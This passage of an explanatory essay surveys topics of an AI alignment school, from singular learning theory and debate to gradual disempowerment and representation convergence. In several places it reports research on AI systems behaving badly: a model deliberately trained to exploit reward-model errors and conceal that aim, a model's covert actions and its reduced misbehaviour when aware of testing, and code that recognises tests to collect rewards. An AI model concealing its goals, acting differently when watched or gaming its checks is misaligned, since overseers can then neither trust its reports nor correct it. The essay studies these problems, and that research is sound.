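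Interpretability has limits too. Finding the circuit behind one behaviour does not rule out other circuits for the same behaviour, or a harmful circuit elsewhere in the network. To show that a circuit matters, a researcher has to alter it and see whether the output changes, which is itself a behavioural test. And a researcher who knows that a model contains a mechanism for deception still does not know how often ordinary users will trigger it. Evaluations are better suited to measuring that, provided the model behaves normally during them.

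The second half of the topic, the science of deep learning, concerns how training produces these mechanisms. It overlaps with the next topic on the list.

### Prosaic alignment and theory

The fifth topic was alignment theory, which the organisers contrasted with "prosaic" approaches. Prosaic alignment means working with current systems and methods, on the assumption that powerful AI will be built in much the same way. The organisers said theory aims for deeper understanding and results that generalise better.

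The case for prosaic work is that researchers can test it. Ouyang and colleagues found within one project that their method reduced fabrication but did little to reduce bias. If future systems resemble current ones, these improvements will accumulate, and problems will appear while the systems are still weak enough for people to correct.

The case for theory rests on situations where nobody can run the test beforehand. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compared AI to the steam engine, which needed a science to prevent disasters. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, so engineers can build useful machines without a theory. But they learned partly from boilers that exploded, and the people who worry most about advanced AI doubt that anyone would get the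 chance to try a new design after the first serious accident.

Hoogland's preferred theory, singular learning theory, relates a model's training data to its internal structure. One of its central results concerns an idealised learner choosing between different solutions to a task. The learner favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.12 and λ = 5, and a complicated one has L = 0.10 and λ = 10. With 1,000 examples the totals are about 155 and 169, so the simple solution wins. With 10,000 they are about 1,246 and 1,092, and the complicated one wins. More data of the same kind can therefore change what a model has learned, and not just how well it has learned it.

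If one solution were honesty and the other were pleasing the user, a developer would want to know where the change occurs. But the formula describes an idealised Bayesian learner, not the training procedures developers use, and it doesn't show which solution is honest.

Theory was a broad category in 2024. *Announcing ILIAD*, a call for a conference of more than 100 researchers in Berkeley that August, listed singular learning theory next to agent foundations, the subject of Abram Demski's talks in 2018. Theory also overlaps with prosaic work more than the organisers' wording implies. DPO, for example, was derived in a few lines of algebra, and developers could use it immediately on existing models. Theoretical and prosaic researchers disagree mainly about how much future systems will differ from current ones, and whether a useful theory can be developed before those systems arrive.

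### Many stakeholders and many AI systems

The last topic was alignment in complex systems and multi-agent settings. The organisers first asked what the AI should be aligned to. They argued that realistic situations usually involve several stakeholders and many interacting AI systems, and that any solution to the alignment problem therefore has to work there.

The argument about stakeholders applies even to a single chatbot. In the talk *What does it mean for AI to be “aligned”?*, given on the second day of the Prague school, Kirk (2024) asked what it means to align language models to hundreds of millions of people with different values and political beliefs. RLHF resolves these differences by default, and it can turn a modest majority among the labelers into near-unanimity in the model's answers. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a blunt answer and 40% prefer a gentle one. The reward model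 fits this with a difference in reward of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β = 0.1, the fully trained model gives the blunt answer about 98% of the time.

Interaction between AI systems causes a different problem, even if every system is perfectly loyal to its owner. For example, two farmers might share a well, each using an AI to control their pump. If both AIs pump moderately, each farmer earns 3. If both pump hard, the well runs low and each farmer earns 1. If only one pumps hard, its owner earns 4 and the neighbour earns 0. An AI that maximises only its owner's income will pump hard whatever the other does, so both farmers end up with 1.

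People have faced such problems for a long time. *Cross-disciplinary insights into Alignment in Humans and Machines*, a 2024 tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, presented markets, laws and political processes as ways of aligning individuals with the well-being of others. For example, the farmers could agree on a limit and fine anyone who exceeds it.

One could reply that aligning one system with one principal, the person or organisation it acts for, is a separate problem and should come first. *Social and Philosophical Dimensions of AI Alignment* (Baum, 2023) partly supports the separation. It distinguishes choosing a concept of what to align AI to, which is mainly moral philosophy, from designing systems that implement it, which is mainly computer science. Getting developers to use those designs is a third task, mainly for social science and politics. The farmers' case also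 partly supports the reply, because an agreement about the well is of little use if neither farmer can get an AI to keep to it.

But it is hard to identify a single principal in practice. When a user asked for something harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The user, the labelers, OpenAI and the people who might be harmed all had a stake in the same answer, and the researchers had to rank their interests before training the model. They acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model with a specific group of people, mostly labelers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

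The reply is therefore right about the engineering: researchers can study how to make a system follow a given goal without settling whose goal it should be, and much of the rest of the 2024 list does this. The reply is less convincing as a plan for deploying AI, because every deployed system already ranks the people it affects in some way. The organisers' claim holds for a complete solution to alignment, but a partial solution can be valuable without meeting that standard.

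## The 2025 and 2026 lists: society after advanced AI, and old risk arguments re-examined

The last item on the 2024 list was the question of what alignment means among many people and AI systems. For the July 2025 school, the organisers grouped their topics into three areas, two of which involved this question.

The area on technical alignment research covered behavioural evaluations, mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight and model organisms of misalignment. The area on AI strategy and systemic alignment covered timelines (forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive), governance, economic models of AI development, and the risk of gradual disempowerment once AI systems can do most of what people do. The area on foundational frameworks covered cooperation between agents, theories of agency, bounded rationality and realistic models of goal-directed behaviour.

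Besides Hubinger, Siegel and Hammond, the ten confirmed speakers included Fazl Barez of Oxford; Standa Fort, who had left Anthropic and DeepMind for a start-up; Gavin Leech of Cambridge and Arb Research; and Torben Swoboda of KU Leuven and Vlerick Business School.

### Scalable oversight and model organisms

RLHF works only as well as people can judge a model's answers. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot judge unaided. One way is to divide the work. A person who cannot check a 300-page report might ask AI assistants to check each claim, and look only at the claims the assistants dispute. This catches a wrong figure more easily than a flaw in the report's overall argument.

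Another way is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Its proponents hope that people can recognise a good refutation even when they could not have found it themselves. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. People judging debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. But these judges only lacked information, and the debaters could show them verified quotations. Debate may help less when the judge has all the evidence and still cannot follow it.

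Model organisms of misalignment are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can study it, much as biologists study fruit flies. Because the researchers know the fault, they can test whether a method detects it. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, including Hubinger, described a model they had trained to exploit errors in the reward models used for RLHF, and to conceal this aim. They asked four teams to find the fault. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed.

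One successful method was to search the training data, which contained documents the researchers had written to plant the fault. A fault that arises by accident may leave no such documents, so it would probably be harder for auditors to find than the one in this experiment.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without AI systems seizing power. Most accounts of an AI catastrophe involve such a seizure.

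Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people's labour and thought, a dependence the researchers consider more important. Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because employers need workers. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and by the researchers' figures payments for labour make up around 60%.

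Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left other work to people. AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work, including decisions about hiring and investment. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals and may go out of business. Students and employers who expect automation also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace. As wages fall, people lose influence as workers and as customers.

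Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. States that live off oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and automated security forces would not refuse orders.

According to the argument about culture, an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended in the past to disappear along with them. If AI systems can also produce and spread ideas, such an ideology can survive without healthy human followers.

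Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a well-functioning state tried to repair a failing economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, the problem would move from the economy to the state. People would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying against the tax. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect societal systems to fail together, even if no AI system seeks power and each one does what its operator asks.

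In the milder outcome they describe, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. The proposed remedies include measuring how many major decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because any country that adopts them loses income to countries that do not. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

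### Who would lose power?

The most serious published objection is that somebody will own the AI systems. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. If AI replaces every worker and output grows to 300, the owners receive all 300. People who own no capital receive nothing, but all the income still goes to humans. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, concludes that the argument points to extreme concentration of power among a few people, unless the AI systems are misaligned.

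The notes make the same point about governments. Only a few dozen people lead the dominant states and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would know they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to make a deal. The writer guesses that scenarios in which technical alignment is solved but everyone still loses power are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

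Kulveit replied that people can nominally own something without controlling it. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King does not decide how to spend them. AI systems working for a ministry would probably serve the ministry as an institution, and the minister might come to approve decisions that nobody expected him to change. Another reader pointed out that English kings lost their power largely through war and revolution, which makes them a poor example of a gradual and peaceful loss.

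In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit also answered people who expect aligned AI systems to solve the problem later. He argued that companies and governments will build those systems, and that by then weaker AI may already have changed these institutions' goals. An individual therefore cannot assume the resulting system will represent them.

Even personal representatives might not be enough. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors imagined several states in an arms race, each with a loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to make a threat they could not take back. He was unsure which, and thought it depended on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes more intelligent at once.

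These replies describe ways even the powerful could lose control, but give little reason to think this is likely. The objection is therefore fairly strong against the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered. It is much less reassuring for ordinary citizens, who could lose their influence whether or not the powerful keep control.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, made a different criticism. He argued that the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow them down, such as organised resistance. He thinks people's expectations of advanced AI could cause an abrupt social upheaval before the technology arrives. His point about resistance is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and regulation and explain why they expect both to weaken. But they do not say how quickly, and a great deal depends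 on the timing, because strikes are effective only while employers still need workers.

### Three older arguments for AI risk

The organisers put "Arguments for AI risk revisited" first on the 2026 list. They promised to examine how well the classical arguments matched a decade of evidence, and named discontinuities, mesa-optimization and scheming.

A discontinuity is a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. It would be dangerous because developers could not first try their safeguards on slightly weaker systems. In March 2025 the evaluation organisation METR estimated how long skilled people need for the software tasks that AI models complete with a 50% success rate. That time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The steady trend is evidence against a large jump during those years, at least on this measure. However, at that rate the time grows 64-fold in three and a half years,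 which leaves little time for testing even without a jump. Growth could also speed up if AI systems take over more of AI research.

Mesa-optimization occurs when training, which is itself a search for good parameters, produces a network that runs its own search. That search may have a different objective from the one used in training. For example, a delivery robot that had learned to seek red doors instead of making deliveries would plan efficient routes to red doors, even in towns it had never seen.

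In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found evidence of internal planning in a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its designers had given it no explicit planning procedure. The researchers could read the network's plans for moving the boxes from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network acted on the altered plan. This supports the claim that training can produce planners, but the experiment did not test whether such planners acquire the wrong goals.

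Scheming means pretending to share the developers' goals while pursuing others, typically by behaving well in tests to avoid correction. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported on an attempt to reduce scheming through training. They taught OpenAI's o3 model to consult written principles against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more aware of being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduces covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

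### Post-training today

Post-training is the further training developers give a language model after it has learned to predict text. The organisers planned to explain what it involves at leading companies, and listed character training, mid-training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Mid-training usually comes before post-training, despite its place on this list. Developers continue training the model to predict text, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, often with a lot of mathematics and code. They can also add documents about how an AI system behaves. Marks and colleagues used such documents to deliberately introduce a fault, but a developer could use the same technique to encourage good behaviour.

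Character training gives a model a stable set of traits, such as curiosity or a willingness to disagree. In the version Anthropic described in 2024, the model writes several answers to a message and ranks them by how well they fit a written description of its character, and the developers then train it on the rankings. This method needs fewer human labelers, but it relies on the model's own understanding of the description, and a model can learn to sound honest more easily than to be honest.

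In RLVR, a program checks the model's answer and gives a reward if it is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the approach in January 2025 with its R1 models. Its method has the model answer each problem several times and gives each answer a score:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model learns nothing from a problem if all eight answers are right or all are wrong, so developers need problems it solves only some of the time. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition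 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

RLVR removes the human evaluator whom a model could flatter, but the checking program can have gaps. A model rewarded for code that passes certain tests may write code that recognises those tests and returns the expected results, which is a form of specification gaming. The method also needs answers that a program can check, so it does not work for qualities such as the kindness of a condolence letter.

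### The psychology of language models

The organisers promised that the topic "Understanding AIs" would cover approaches ranging from mechanistic interpretability to "LLM psychology". Researchers in LLM psychology describe a large language model (LLM) by its traits, habits and ways of talking about itself, as psychologists describe people without tracing individual neurons. Kulveit lists the field among his research interests and recommends his own three-layer model as an introduction to it.

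The surface layer in this model consists of stock reactions to particular cues, such as refusing a request because it contains an alarming word. The character layer beneath it is a fairly consistent personality that comes from training. The deepest layer is the predictor, which learned from a very wide range of text and can continue it in almost any voice. Filan had described two layers, and Kulveit in effect divides the upper one into reflexes and character.

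Suppose a chemistry teacher asks a chatbot which cleaning products produce poisonous gas. A stock refusal would come from the surface layer. If the teacher explains that the question is for a safety lesson, the chatbot may draw on the character layer and give sensible advice. In a long fictional dialogue, the chatbot might answer in a different voice, because the predictor is continuing the story.

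Kulveit based the model mainly on extensive conversations with chatbots, especially Anthropic's Claude, and nobody has identified the layers as separate parts of a network. The model's value depends on whether it predicts behaviour. Researchers could test, for instance, its implication that stock refusals should be easier to change through conversation than the underlying character.

### Do different systems learn the same concepts?

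A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. Work on representational alignment compares how different systems arrange these points. If AI systems form much the same concepts as people, researchers will find it easier to locate a concept such as "harm" inside a network and to tell the network what they want.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that many kinds of cognitive systems will converge on certain compact summaries of information useful for prediction. For example, a tank of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough for most predictions about its effect on distant objects, so any capable learner has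 a reason to discover them. The hypothesis also holds that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. Even if the hypothesis is true, an AI system could have the same concept of harm as people and still not care about avoiding harm.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the related Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from text and others from images. Their main measurement compares which items a vision model and a language model place close together. In a set of 1,000 captioned pictures, for example, it would compare the ten pictures that the vision model places closest to a picture of a beagle with the ten captions that the language model places closest to the beagle's caption. If four of those captions belong to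 four of those pictures, the overlap is 0.4, whereas chance alone would give about 0.01. Better language models had a higher average overlap with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, well above chance but far from 1.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers do not agree on what the models are converging to. Gröger and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Larger networks have more layers, so a researcher who reports the best match between any two layers is more likely to find a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after shuffling the data.

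According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the trend for measures that compare the overall arrangement of points, but the trend in neighbour overlap remained. Larger models are therefore more alike in which items they place close together, though Gröger and colleagues did not find the same trend in the distances between items.

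*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the correction itself can make the overall trend disappear when researchers apply it to the best match across layers. Agreement about neighbours is thus fairly well established, but wider convergence remains an open question.

Five days before the organisers published their 2026 call, Kulveit proposed a more modest view in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*. He suggests that learning systems come to share concepts in the way that sharks and dolphins came to look alike, through similar pressures in similar surroundings, despite very different ancestors. Their agreement could be real and useful but still break down under a different architecture or kind of training. If he is right, a model trained on human text might lose its human-like concepts during long training on other tasks, and developers would have to keep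 checking for them.

### Aligning a civilisation

The final topic for 2026, complex systems alignment, returned to the subject of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The organisers asked what alignment means for AI systems embedded in an ecosystem of people, institutions and other AI systems, and how to align a civilisation after artificial general intelligence. In that paper, Kulveit and colleagues had called for research on this under the name "ecosystem alignment", drawing on ecology and institutional economics. They admitted that nobody had a compelling picture of a society in which highly capable AI systems did much of the work and people kept meaningful influence.

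Kulveit and Gavenčiak's research group, ACS, also works mainly on this topic. Kulveit's other listed interests include theories of cooperation, bounded rationality and LLM psychology, which all appear on the 2025 or 2026 list. His profile also includes announcements of workshops on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria" from June 2025 and April 2026. Several titles on Gavenčiak's profile are about AI evaluations, a topic of the 2025 school. The organisers may have chosen these themes because they work on them, or they may do both because they think the problems are important. Much of the rest of the programme, including RLVR and mechanistic interpretability, comes mainly from research by other groups.
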